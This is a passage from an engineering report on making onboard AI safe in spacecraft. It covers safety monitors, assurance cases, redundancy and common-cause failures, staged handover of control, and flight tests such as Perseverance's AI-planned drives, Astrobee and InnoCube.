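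For visual navigation, a safety envelope is a much better choice today than formal proof. Nobody can mathematically define every possible image of a satellite, and the best pose networks are too large for solvers. Even a perfect proof would not rule out a stuck pose estimate, because a frozen camera feed could still cause one. Formal proof makes more sense for a very small network with a few well-defined inputs, or for the monitor itself.

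### How much evidence does each category need?

Spacecraft teams already use independent reviewers for critical software, but reviewers who read code learn little from a list of weights. Petrucci (2025), in *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, a talk from the spacecraft manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, proposes different evidence for each criticality category:

| Category | Proposed evidence |
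|---|---|
| C | Basic testing and documentation |
| B | Checks that the data are good and representative, plus an independent assessment of the model |
| A | Formal verification, redundancy, continuous monitoring and analysis of what can be proved |

The proposal suits the pose network in category B. An independent team would check its requirements, training data, accuracy and deployment risks, and might notice a blind spot that its developers share. Category A's formal verification requirement would probably exclude the network. The talk describes a method but gives no mission results, and Petrucci lists rare situations and changing data among the remaining problems.

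Formal standards for machine-learning software are not yet finished. ECSS (2025) revised its general software standard in April of that year, and by November its document list included a standard for verifying machine-learning software, marked as in production or planned. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a project to develop verification methods and try them on three uses, including visual navigation. ESA describes the project as a step towards extending the handbook. In aviation, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for a machine-learning standard that is still a draft.

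### An assurance case for the approach

An assurance case connects all this evidence to a specific claim, in a form that others can audit, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). A small part of the case for the approach might be:

- **Claim:** a stuck distance estimate will not bring the spacecraft within 20 metres of the target.
- **Argument:** the rangefinder measures the distance independently, the monitor detects the disagreement, and the thrusters can stop the spacecraft in time at every permitted speed.
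- **Evidence:** the timing calculation, the analysis of fault containment regions, measurements of thruster strength, and 3,000 trials with injected faults.
- **Remaining doubts:** the thrusters may weaken, or a reflective surface may mislead both the camera and the rangefinder.

Writing down the doubts gives reviewers something specific to challenge. For instance, if the thrusters could lose a fifth of their thrust, the team has to repeat the calculation with weaker braking.

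Petrucci's proposal builds on AMLAS, a method for making such cases for machine learning in which each stage of development produces its own evidence and argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that if a model fails verification, developers may have to return to an earlier stage, such as data collection. Changing the claim to match the result would leave the original hazard in place, even though it would be easier.

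### Giving the AI control in stages

Some doubts can only be settled in orbit. Anderson and Simske (2025), in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations*, recommend starting in passive mode, in which the AI runs beside the existing system but controls nothing. It then takes on low-risk tasks, and people give it more authority as they gain confidence. The example mission could use these stages:

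| Stage | What the network controls | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, while the spacecraft navigates by other means | Its estimates agree with the other sensors in varied light |
| 2 | The approach from 100 to 80 metres, followed by a retreat | Steering is stable and the monitor rarely has to intervene |
| 3 | The approach from 100 to 60 metres, followed by a retreat | Errors stay within limits as the target fills more of the image |
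| 4 | The full approach to 40 metres | Operators approve each attempt |

The second stage gives the network some control, which is necessary to reveal errors that grow through the steering. In passive mode another system steers, so the network's errors do not affect the path and the next image is the same whether the network's last estimate was right or wrong. Engineers can also test the monitor during the early stages by feeding it a false distance estimate while the spacecraft is far enough away to recover.

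Anderson and Simske argue that people should always be able to override the AI. But people on the ground cannot be the main protection against the stuck estimate, since they would have at most 22 seconds to receive the data, understand the problem and send a command. Under NASA's requirements for crewed spacecraft, as Hodson and colleagues describe them, functions whose loss could be catastrophic must be able to work without human help, and people must be able to monitor and control the system where necessary to prevent a catastrophe. In the example, operators decide when an approach starts and can order a retreat at any time, while the monitor handles emergencies that are too fast for them.

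### Which data would reveal a silent error?

Operators need more than the usual telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground. Normal temperatures, power readings and program status would not have revealed the Zynq board's wrong answers. ECSS recommends also recording missing or malformed inputs, invalid outputs and how close the outputs come to the safety cage's limits. When the cage rejects an output, the log should include the values from just before and during the event.

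For the approach, the most useful number is probably the difference between the camera's distance estimate and the rangefinder's reading. Storing it as two bytes once a second takes 1,200 bytes for a ten-minute approach, far less than one uncompressed one-megapixel image. If the difference grows over several approaches, it may show that the camera is ageing before any alarm goes off. Operators can also request the network's output for a stored test image and a checksum of its weights. If the output is wrong but the checksum is correct, the fault is probably not in the stored weights.

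### What has to be tested again after an update?

An update can correct a weakness found in orbit, but it can also make the network worse at something it did well before. Wang and colleagues recommend testing a revised system on both the problem that prompted the update and the full range of conditions it had to handle originally. The test approaches should be different from those used to develop the update. How much to repeat depends on the change:

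| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | Model and compression tests, flight-processor tests, and closed-loop trials with injected faults |
| New number format or compiler | Compression tests and everything after them |
| New camera calibration | Distance and orientation accuracy, false alarms, and closed-loop trials |
| New alarm threshold | False alarms and the response time for every failure that relies on the monitor |

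New weights also invalidate any formal proof or stored checksum that applied to the old ones.

Recorded flight data help to show whether the new network interprets old images better, but they cannot show whether it steers safely, because a different estimate would have led to a different path and different images. Closed-loop simulation and hardware trials are needed to test its steering.

ECSS advises against replacing a working network all at once. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs beside the old one, but the spacecraft uses only the old version's outputs. In a canary deployment, the new version handles a small share of the work at first, and more if it performs well. A satellite that sorts thousands of images can easily give a new network one image in a hundred. A spacecraft's approach to a target is harder to divide, so the new network might first control only the part farthest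 from the target.

The old network should stay available in case the new one fails, but restoring its weights may not be enough. Wang and colleagues point out that the software's memory and its estimate of the spacecraft's state must also match the current physical situation. If operators restore the old network during an approach, the navigation filter may still contain a wrong speed calculated from the new network's estimates. They should first move the spacecraft to a safe distance using other sensors, then restart the filter with fresh measurements, and only then let the old network steer.

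## How much protection do several layers give together?

Every layer lets some errors through. Multiplying the fractions they miss gives a good estimate of their combined effect only if the layers miss unrelated errors. They often miss the same ones, and multiplying can then greatly overstate how safe the spacecraft is.

### A tempting calculation

Suppose a chip has 45 silent corruptions during a mission, about what Google's Trillium test implies for five years in orbit. The percentages that follow are illustrative, not measured. If 10 percent of the corruptions change the network's answer, the mission has 4.5 wrong answers. A check on the output misses 10 percent of those, and the safety envelope misses 1 percent of what remains:

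45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0045 dangerous events

That is one dangerous event in about 220 missions. Suppose that 5 percent of wrong answers defeat both protections through a shared cause, such as a memory fault that affects the network, the check and the monitor. These add 4.5 × 0.05, or 0.225, dangerous events per mission. The total is then about 0.23 per mission, some fifty times higher, and roughly one mission in five has at least one dangerous event.

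| Wrong answers that defeat both protections | Dangerous events if the check misses 10% of the rest | Dangerous events if the check misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

If the layers have no shared cause of failure, making one check ten times better reduces the mission's risk by a factor of ten, but if 5 percent of failures have a shared cause, the same improvement reduces the risk by less than 2 percent.

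The last step of the tempting calculation is wrong because it should use the envelope's miss rate for errors that have already passed the check. In the 5 percent case, that rate is about 35 percent, not 1 percent.

### What can defeat several layers at once?

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Hodson and colleagues list four sources: shared software, including compilers; shared hardware designs or manufacturing methods; shared physical space, where one fire or solar storm can reach everything; and shared external connections such as power, clock and reset signals. In their example, an overvoltage on one power line could disable three fault containment regions unless designers give two of them special protection.

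Onboard AI adds further possibilities:

| What the layers share | How it can defeat more than one |
|---|---|
| Power, clock or reset signal | One disturbance stops the AI computer and the monitor |
| Memory | A flipped bit changes a value that the AI and the check both read |
| Camera | Glare spoils the estimate and the measurement used to check it |
| Training data | Two networks fail in a condition that was missing from both training sets |
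| Simulator | One misunderstanding affects the training, the tests and the monitor's limits |
| Requirement | Every part correctly enforces the wrong rule |

A mistaken requirement is especially hard to find because every part passes its own tests. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps.

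A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. As a result, one wrong assumption about what makes a fuel computer healthy disabled both the fuel system and its independent alarm.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

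Triple modular redundancy works well against hardware wear because parts tend to wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not follow for design faults in software. Engineers still hoped that redundancy would help through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and a majority vote is meant to remove each team's mistakes.

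*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and was then run on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 each gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

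Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

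Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three.

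One bad program accounts for more than half of the 387 average, and two good programs can outvote it. Of the groups of three, 11,844 never failed, while the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, close to the worst group's 419. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them. When two programs in a group share a mistake like that, their wrong answer wins the vote.

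A broader test suggests that the problem extends beyond missile interceptors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30 percent.

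None of these experiments used a spacecraft's vision network. But the three separately trained pose networks described earlier also failed together on a few photographs, so there is little reason to think networks are an exception.

### Why can't engineers multiply two failure rates?

Some inputs are harder than others, and that alone is enough to make failures correlated. Suppose 1 percent of a docking camera's images contain glare. Two networks each fail on 10 percent of the glare images and never on the rest, so each has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the glare images, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all images, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

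The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller, is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that A and B fail on a particular input. Their covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. It can also be negative. If A fails in glare and B only in darkness, they fail together less often than the product of their failure rates, so a good second sensor has different weaknesses from the first. Engineers seldom know the covariance, so they usually can't calculate how often both will fail together from their individual failure rates.

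### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this difficulty for one kind of system. Their work started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby call a backup like this a "possibly perfect" channel, where perfect means it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs.

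Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system can then fail on a particular demand only if A fails on that demand and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

This multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect depends on its design as a whole, which is the same on hard and easy demands. A failure by A suggests that the current demand is hard, but that doesn't make B's design more likely to be imperfect. Multiplying by B's failure rate instead could be wrong, because B may be more likely to fail on the demands that defeat A.

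The result also limits long-term risk. If engineers put the probability that B is imperfect at one in 1,000, the chance that both channels ever fail together is at most one in 1,000, however many demands the system handles. Two channels with ordinary failure rates offer no such limit, since repeated use will eventually produce a joint failure.

For a spacecraft, several conditions matter:

- Either channel must be able to make the spacecraft safe without the other. Near another satellite, that requires an escape route as well as an alarm.
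- The claim of perfection has to cover B's whole design, including its sensors and its requirements. A proof that the code matches a mistaken specification is not enough.
- Someone has to estimate A's failure rate from tests that resemble the mission. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.
- The basic calculation leaves out hardware failures. Radiation can flip a bit in a perfectly designed monitor, so engineers have to add that risk separately.

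A second neural network would not qualify as B, because nobody can convincingly claim that it is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it is perfect for practical purposes. Tests cannot come close to showing that a vision network meets even this weaker requirement.

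There is also a subtler problem, because people's beliefs about the two channels may be linked. If A fails a test in a way that suggests its developers misunderstood the task, confidence in B should fall too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In the example, channel A fails once in 1,000 demands, channel B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is one in 100,000. Multiplying the figures for A and B and then adding C gives about two failures in 100,000 demands. If engineers improved both channels to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would fall only to about one in 100,000 because of C.

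Littlewood and Rushby use a similar formula for a monitor that watches another system continuously. It includes a term for mechanisms the two share, such as sensors. Suppose a docking network causes a dangerous command in one approach in 100, and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Together they would fail in at most one approach in 100,000. If the parts they share fail dangerously once in 10,000 approaches, those parts cause about ten times as many failures as everything else.

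Littlewood and Rushby suggest that probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing them. The figures are expert judgements, and a single failure of B in testing would disprove the claim that B is perfect. The formula is most useful for finding which part of the system limits its safety.

### What do added protections cost?

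Every layer of protection uses power, and the satellite must get rid of the resulting heat. Duplicating calculations also takes time, as in the redundancy mode of the accelerator described earlier.

Extra parts can even make a system less reliable. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy doesn't help if the individual components are too unreliable. Suppose a chip has a 60 percent chance of failing before a long mission ends. With three such chips and a majority vote, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³, or about 65 percent, so a single chip would be more reliable.

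A backup is also useless if the main unit's failure goes undetected. Hodson and colleagues compare two models of a computer with a spare. Predicted reliability over a year is 62 percent higher when the spare always takes over than when some failures go undetected. The difference matters because engineers typically assume that built-in self-tests and watchdog timers detect fewer than half of all failures.

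False alarms may be the most serious drawback of a safety monitor during a docking approach. In a hypothetical case, one approach in 1,000 would end in a collision without a monitor, and the monitor prevents 99 percent of those collisions. The monitor checks the spacecraft once a second for 600 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks, so about 6 percent of approaches end in a needless retreat. If one retreat in 1,000 causes a collision, the monitor still reduces the collision risk by a factor of about 15, but false alarms cause most of the remaining collisions. If more than about one retreat in 60 caused a collision, the spacecraft would be safer without the monitor.

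This has happened in aviation, though without a crash. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

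Improving the AI can also make a monitor less effective. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a self-driving car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor, and found that further training could make the controller safer but the car as a whole less safe. For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 95, leaving 5. Training reduces the errors to 40, but mostly removes those that the monitor caught easily. If the monitor now catches only 30 of the 40, it misses 10. A satellite operator who uploads a better network therefore can't assume that the monitor will still catch the same share of errors.

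Finally, protections can interfere with each other even when every part works correctly. In the made-up approach from the mission-verification example, the monitor allows the camera and rangefinder distances to differ by up to 3 metres, the sum of their largest permitted errors. Suppose the AI chip switches to redundancy mode to protect against radiation, and each estimate reaches the monitor half a second later. At 0.5 metres per second, the spacecraft moves 0.25 metres in that time, so the two readings can now differ by 3.25 metres. The monitor, which protects against collision, may then raise a false alarm and order a retreat, even though the network still meets its accuracy requirement for the moment when the camera took the image, the rangefinder is accurate, and the monitor applies its limit correctly.

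### How can engineers keep protections from failing together?

These problems are good reasons to add protections selectively, but not to rely on the AI alone, which would leave its wrong answers unchecked. Engineers can reduce the problems in several ways, each with its own requirements.

A simple monitor has fewer faults and uses little power, but it also has to check the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking its limits directly from the safety case for the whole system instead of from the requirements of individual parts. On the A340, a monitor that checked whether fuel was distributed properly among the tanks would have given a much earlier warning. For docking, a monitor would check distance and closing speed, whether or not the AI computer reports that it is healthy. This works only for hazards that simple sensors can measure, so it would not help with a cloud map.

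Giving the monitor its own computer, power supply, memory and clock removes shared causes of failure, but adds mass, wiring and expense. Hodson and colleagues recommend looking for the connections that remain by examining where equipment sits in the spacecraft, tracing particular threats such as fires or fluid leaks, and searching for common designs and software. Some sharing is unavoidable. A solar storm reaches both computers, and both usually depend on the same thrusters.

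Diversity means making the protections different enough that the same input is unlikely to defeat them all. A camera and a laser rangefinder are a better pair than two networks that use one camera, because glare affects the two sensors differently. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the AI model helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions, which suggests that superficial variety isn't enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it isn't feasible to prove that diverse components fail independently, although tests can give modest confidence that they do or reveal signs that they don't.

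A diverse layer, like the intermediate guard described earlier, can be valuable even if it isn't independent of the other layers. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a limitation system keeps a nuclear plant running within safe bounds. The safety claim depends on a separate shutdown system, but the limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer. A spacecraft could similarly use a learned collision predictor to slow an approach early, so that the simple monitor rarely has to trigger a retreat.

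Joint fault tests are the most direct way to find out whether two protections miss the same errors. In the calculation at the start of this section, about one wrong answer in 1,000 would get past both protections if they were independent. In a test with 3,000 wrong answers, engineers would then expect about 3 to get past both, compared with about 153 under the 5 percent shared cause. Even 300 wrong answers would probably reveal the difference, with about 15 joint misses under the shared cause and fewer than one under independence.

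Engineers should produce the wrong answers through realistic causes, by dazzling the real camera, lowering the supply voltage and corrupting memory that several parts use. Typing a false number into the software would bypass the connections they are looking for. They also have to keep every protection switched on and record what each one did. Such tests can find a shared cause that affects several percent of errors. They cannot rule out one that nobody thought to include, or one that affects only one error in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 wrong answers without a joint miss.

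## What have AI systems flown in space shown?

Ground tests include only the hazards that engineers think of, so flights are a useful check on all four layers of protection. Neural networks have filtered images in orbit since 2020, and AI software has scheduled a Mars rover's work since 2023. In 2025, learned controllers steered a robot on the International Space Station and a satellite, but only for minutes at a time. Most of these systems worked, but in nearly every case people or ordinary software could overrule the AI, or a mistake would have done little harm.

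### Filtering images and choosing targets

An image filter has less control over a spacecraft than other onboard AI because it only decides which data to send to Earth. Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter ran on the Myriad 2, a commercial vision chip, and could not affect the satellite's motion, so a mistake would at worst lose an image. The filter's developers concluded that the hardware was robust to radiation, but Lange and colleagues point out that the developers inferred this only from the network's good results. The chip may have made no errors, or the network may have masked them, and a team choosing a chip for a docking camera would need to know which.

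From 2019 to 2024, the European Space Agency also flew OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which outside teams could test their software. Some used it to sort images with neural networks.

AI can also choose what to observe. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested a method called dynamic targeting on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite with a commercial AI processor. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead, and its software checked that image for clouds to decide whether to take the planned picture. This took less than 90 seconds, too little time for anyone on the ground to overrule the decision, but a wrong decision would only have wasted an observation.

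### Planning a rover's day and its route

Planning gives AI more authority, because one decision can affect hours of work. The longest record comes from NASA's Perseverance rover. For more than two years after landing on Mars in 2021, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed in advance. Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule as the rover works, based on current conditions and how long each activity actually takes, according to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. If a drive ends early, for example, the rover can start its next task instead of waiting. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 percent.

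On Board Planner is a scheduling program, not a neural network, and people still choose what the rover should do. Its three years of use provide good evidence that a spacecraft can make some of its own decisions, but little evidence about learned models.

A learned model first planned part of the Mars rover's route in December 2025. JPL's engineers gave Claude, a vision-language model from Anthropic, orbital images and information from years of driving the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised it and wrote the driving commands. Claude ran on Earth, so the drive did not test AI hardware in space.

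Before sending these commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. For example, they divided the route through a narrow corridor more precisely because the rover's own photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples beside it. On Mars, the rover's existing navigation software, AutoNav, could steer around obstacles between the planned points.

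Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. NASA announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Given the changes Anthropic describes, this is not true of the final version, though it may be true of Claude's draft. The engineers estimate that the method would halve route-planning time.

The two AI-planned drives account for about 1 percent of the distance Perseverance has driven. NASA (2026) reported that by 11 October 2026, the rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world, passing the Opportunity rover's record of about 45 kilometres. Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that by August 2026, Perseverance was covering almost all its distance without direct human intervention, but that NASA was still testing the AI route planner.

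### Suggesting a path for conventional software to correct

A network can also suggest a path and leave the final decision to conventional software. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a test of this on 13 February 2025 with Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that flies inside the station by blowing cabin air. The network suggested a path based on the starting point, the goal and the position of any obstacle. An optimisation program then improved the path step by step until it met limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles.

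In a four-hour session, the robot flew 18 trajectories, some of them around obstacles that existed only in software. For each task, the program planned once from the network's suggestion and once from a straight line. These are the average planning times:

| Type of path | Starting from a straight line | Starting from the network's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
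| Rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in the training data | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

With unfamiliar obstacles, most of the paths the network suggested were impossible, for example because they went through an obstacle. The optimisation program repaired them, so the network's mistakes caused a delay of about a second and a half rather than a collision.

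Ground operators stood by to take control if necessary. Locating the robot was a bigger problem than the network. Astrobee estimates its position by recognising visual features, but some parts of the station have few of them, so the estimate drifted even when the planned path was good. The optimisation program could not correct the drift because it used the same estimate. Banerjee and colleagues dealt with this by choosing areas with more features, limiting rotation and adding a way to abort.

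### Turning a satellite

A controller that moves the spacecraft has even more authority, because its errors take effect within seconds. An early project, HOPAS, aimed to test an AI controller of this kind on OPS-SAT. A learned network would have adjusted an ordinary controller's commands, but the full AI control loop ran only in simulation and on the ground (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *LeLaR*).

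Djebko and colleagues then tested a neural network controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities built and launched in January 2025. The satellite orbits about 520 kilometres above the Earth. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Once a second, the network sets the torque of three reaction wheels to turn the satellite. It is small enough for a 40 MHz microcontroller to run in 38 milliseconds.

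The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in contact with the ground and operators could control it live. The network brought the satellite to within 1° of its target direction in 114 seconds. Later sessions ran without supervision, but the team limited them to 15 minutes for safety and to save power. In December, the learned controller and the satellite's default controller each attempted two sequences of turns. The table shows how many turns came within 1° of the target on every axis and stayed there for at least 15 seconds, and how long the successful ones took:

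| Controller | Seven turns, six of them identical | Six different turns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, in orbit | 7, in 44 to 96 s | 6, in 52 to 124 s |
| Learned, in simulation | 7, in 14 to 38 s | 6, in 26 to 96 s |
| Default, in orbit | 3, in 66 to 74 s | 2, in 78 to 134 s |

This does not show that learned controllers are better than conventional ones. The mission's strictest pointing requirement was only 17°, so engineers had not tuned the default controller for precision. The angles come from the satellite's gyroscopes, which the controllers also used. If the gyroscopes drifted, the satellite could have pointed slightly the wrong way while its data still showed success.

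The network's handling of wheel faults is stronger evidence in its favor. Some wheels did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on. They also sometimes stopped responding near zero speed, and in one wheel test the measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The training simulation included none of these faults. They delayed some turns, but the network regained control each time the wheels responded again.

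A safety cage based on the ECSS handbook monitored the satellite. It would have switched off the controller if, for example, the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second. The satellite would then have drifted until operators reset it, which is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. The cage never had to intervene, which is a good sign for the network but leaves the cage untested by a real emergency in orbit. The cage also ran as a separate module of the same attitude-control software, so it was less independent than ECSS recommends for critical uses. Sending the cage a false reading above one of its limits would at least test whether it can shut down the controller in orbit.

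### A failed docking on the space station

An Astrobee experiment did test a fallback in practice. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) replaced the robot's usual controller with a network that set forces and torques directly. They trained it by reinforcement learning, varying the robot's mass and destination, and tested it in simulation and on an air-bearing table before the flight.

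On 27 May 2025, the network controlled the robot for about seven minutes and attempted eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20° in each direction and moved half a metre, but its first attempt to redock failed. Its position error exceeded a preset limit, so the software automatically switched back to the usual controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the robot lost contact with the ground.

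The Simplex approach described earlier worked here during an unplanned failure. But the fallback, the robot's usual controller, was not fully independent. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure and suspect a problem with the robot's position estimate, which both controllers use. A larger error in that estimate could have made both fail.

The learned controller was also less accurate than the usual one in simulation, on the ground and on the station, although it met the robot's accuracy requirements in the successful manoeuvres. Its developers hope that training across many simulated conditions will eventually help robots handle situations such as a failed thruster or an unfamiliar load, but this flight did not test either.

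### What limited the computers on BUPT-1?

These networks needed little computing power. Li and colleagues used the BUPT-1 satellite, which orbits at about 490 kilometres, to test how long more powerful commercial computers can work in space. It carried two Raspberry Pi boards, which are small general-purpose computers, and two Atlas 200 DK AI accelerators. For about four months, the team recorded power, battery charge and the satellite's surface temperature every few seconds.

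Heat was the first limit. One accelerator at full load heated the structure to its 30 °C limit in about nine hours. Two accelerators did so in about 40 minutes. The operating system stopped the first job at about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator at about 110 minutes.

Doubling the heat cut the time by much more than half because a surface loses heat faster as it warms, so its temperature eventually levels off. One accelerator probably warmed the surface to just below the 30 °C limit, where it stayed for hours before slowly exceeding it. Two would have made the temperature level off well above the limit, so the surface passed 30 °C early. Engineers therefore can't estimate a satellite's computing time by adding up the limits for separate chips.

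Energy was the other limit. The computers could use solar power in sunlight, but they drained the battery in the Earth's shadow. In normal operation, the battery was on average 16 percent discharged. Several days of continuous computing raised this to about 35 percent, beyond the design limit of 30 percent. Li and colleagues estimate that raising the average discharge from 25 to 30 percent would shorten the battery's lifetime by about a quarter.

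The team observed no radiation errors and concluded that heat and energy mattered more than radiation for this hardware, at this altitude and over this period. However, zero observed errors is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average of up to about nine a year, which is roughly the rate of silent corruptions that Google's Trillium test implies for a chip running continuously. The team could also easily have missed silent corruptions.

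### Would the same limits apply elsewhere?

The conclusion is reasonable for short missions in similar orbits but much weaker for longer ones. Four months is too short to reveal damage that takes years to accumulate. Lange and colleagues cite an estimate that another commercial AI computer, NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, would last at most two years in low Earth orbit. A short mission may also miss the severe solar storms that a longer one would encounter.

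Beyond low orbit, a satellite may spend long periods in the radiation belts or outside Earth's magnetic field. Radiation could then stop its computer before heat does, or corrupt the computer's output while its temperature is still safe.

The heat and energy figures depend on the satellite too. A larger radiator would allow longer runs. A satellite in almost constant sunlight would rely less on its battery but have fewer chances to cool in Earth's shadow.

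### Keeping long jobs and updates alive

Larger models can overheat a satellite's computer much sooner. On the BUPT satellites, a vision-language model with about two billion weights heated its computer from 45 °C to the shutdown temperature of 55 °C in 48 seconds. Answering a question about a video could take several minutes, and an ordinary program loses its intermediate results at each shutdown, so it may never finish.

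Li and colleagues wrote a program called Rover that regularly saves these results and resumes from them. In orbit, Rover completed most requests, while a comparison program completed none. One request continued through two shutdowns and finished during the third working period. In experiments based on temperatures recorded in orbit, saving the results added 3.7 to 10.4 percent to normal energy use.

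The team also tested SateLight, a system for updating software over a slow radio link. Sending a typical vision program in full at 200 kilobits per second would take 10.7 hours, spread over about two weeks of short contacts. SateLight sends only the differences between versions, so a 10 percent change to the code takes seconds. If an update fails, the satellite can restore the previous version in about 36 seconds without waiting for its next contact. The team tried SateLight on ten applications and carried out a live update on a second satellite, BUPT-2. It is less useful for large models, because even the differences can be too big for the link.

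### Which orbital data centres have flown?

Several companies want to run AI in orbit on a much larger scale, but most of this is still only planned. In 2025, Google announced plans to launch two prototype Suncatcher satellites by early 2027. *Google is launching its AI chips into space* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in late September 2026 the first hardware, with four TPUs, was still awaiting launch on a SpaceX rocket. Heat may be a bigger obstacle for Suncatcher than radiation. SpaceX plans to use Nvidia's graphics processors in its own orbital project, Starmind, according to *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026).

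Systems much smaller than the proposed orbital data centres have already flown. Hewlett Packard Enterprise tested commercial high-performance computers on the International Space Station, which has a crew on board. In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one powerful Nvidia processor, which it used to run a language model. Neither test shows that thousands of such processors could work together for years without repair. Li and colleagues also caution that the announced projects do not prove that very large orbital data centres are practical.

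### How much can short demonstrations prove?

Most of the flights were too short to establish a low failure rate. InnoCube's learned controller completed all 13 turns in the December comparison, but a controller that failed one turn in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 13. Its published results come from five days, so if each day had one session of at most 15 minutes, the network was in control for no more than 75 minutes. By the 50–50 rule described earlier, that record alone would justify only even odds of another 75 minutes without a failure.

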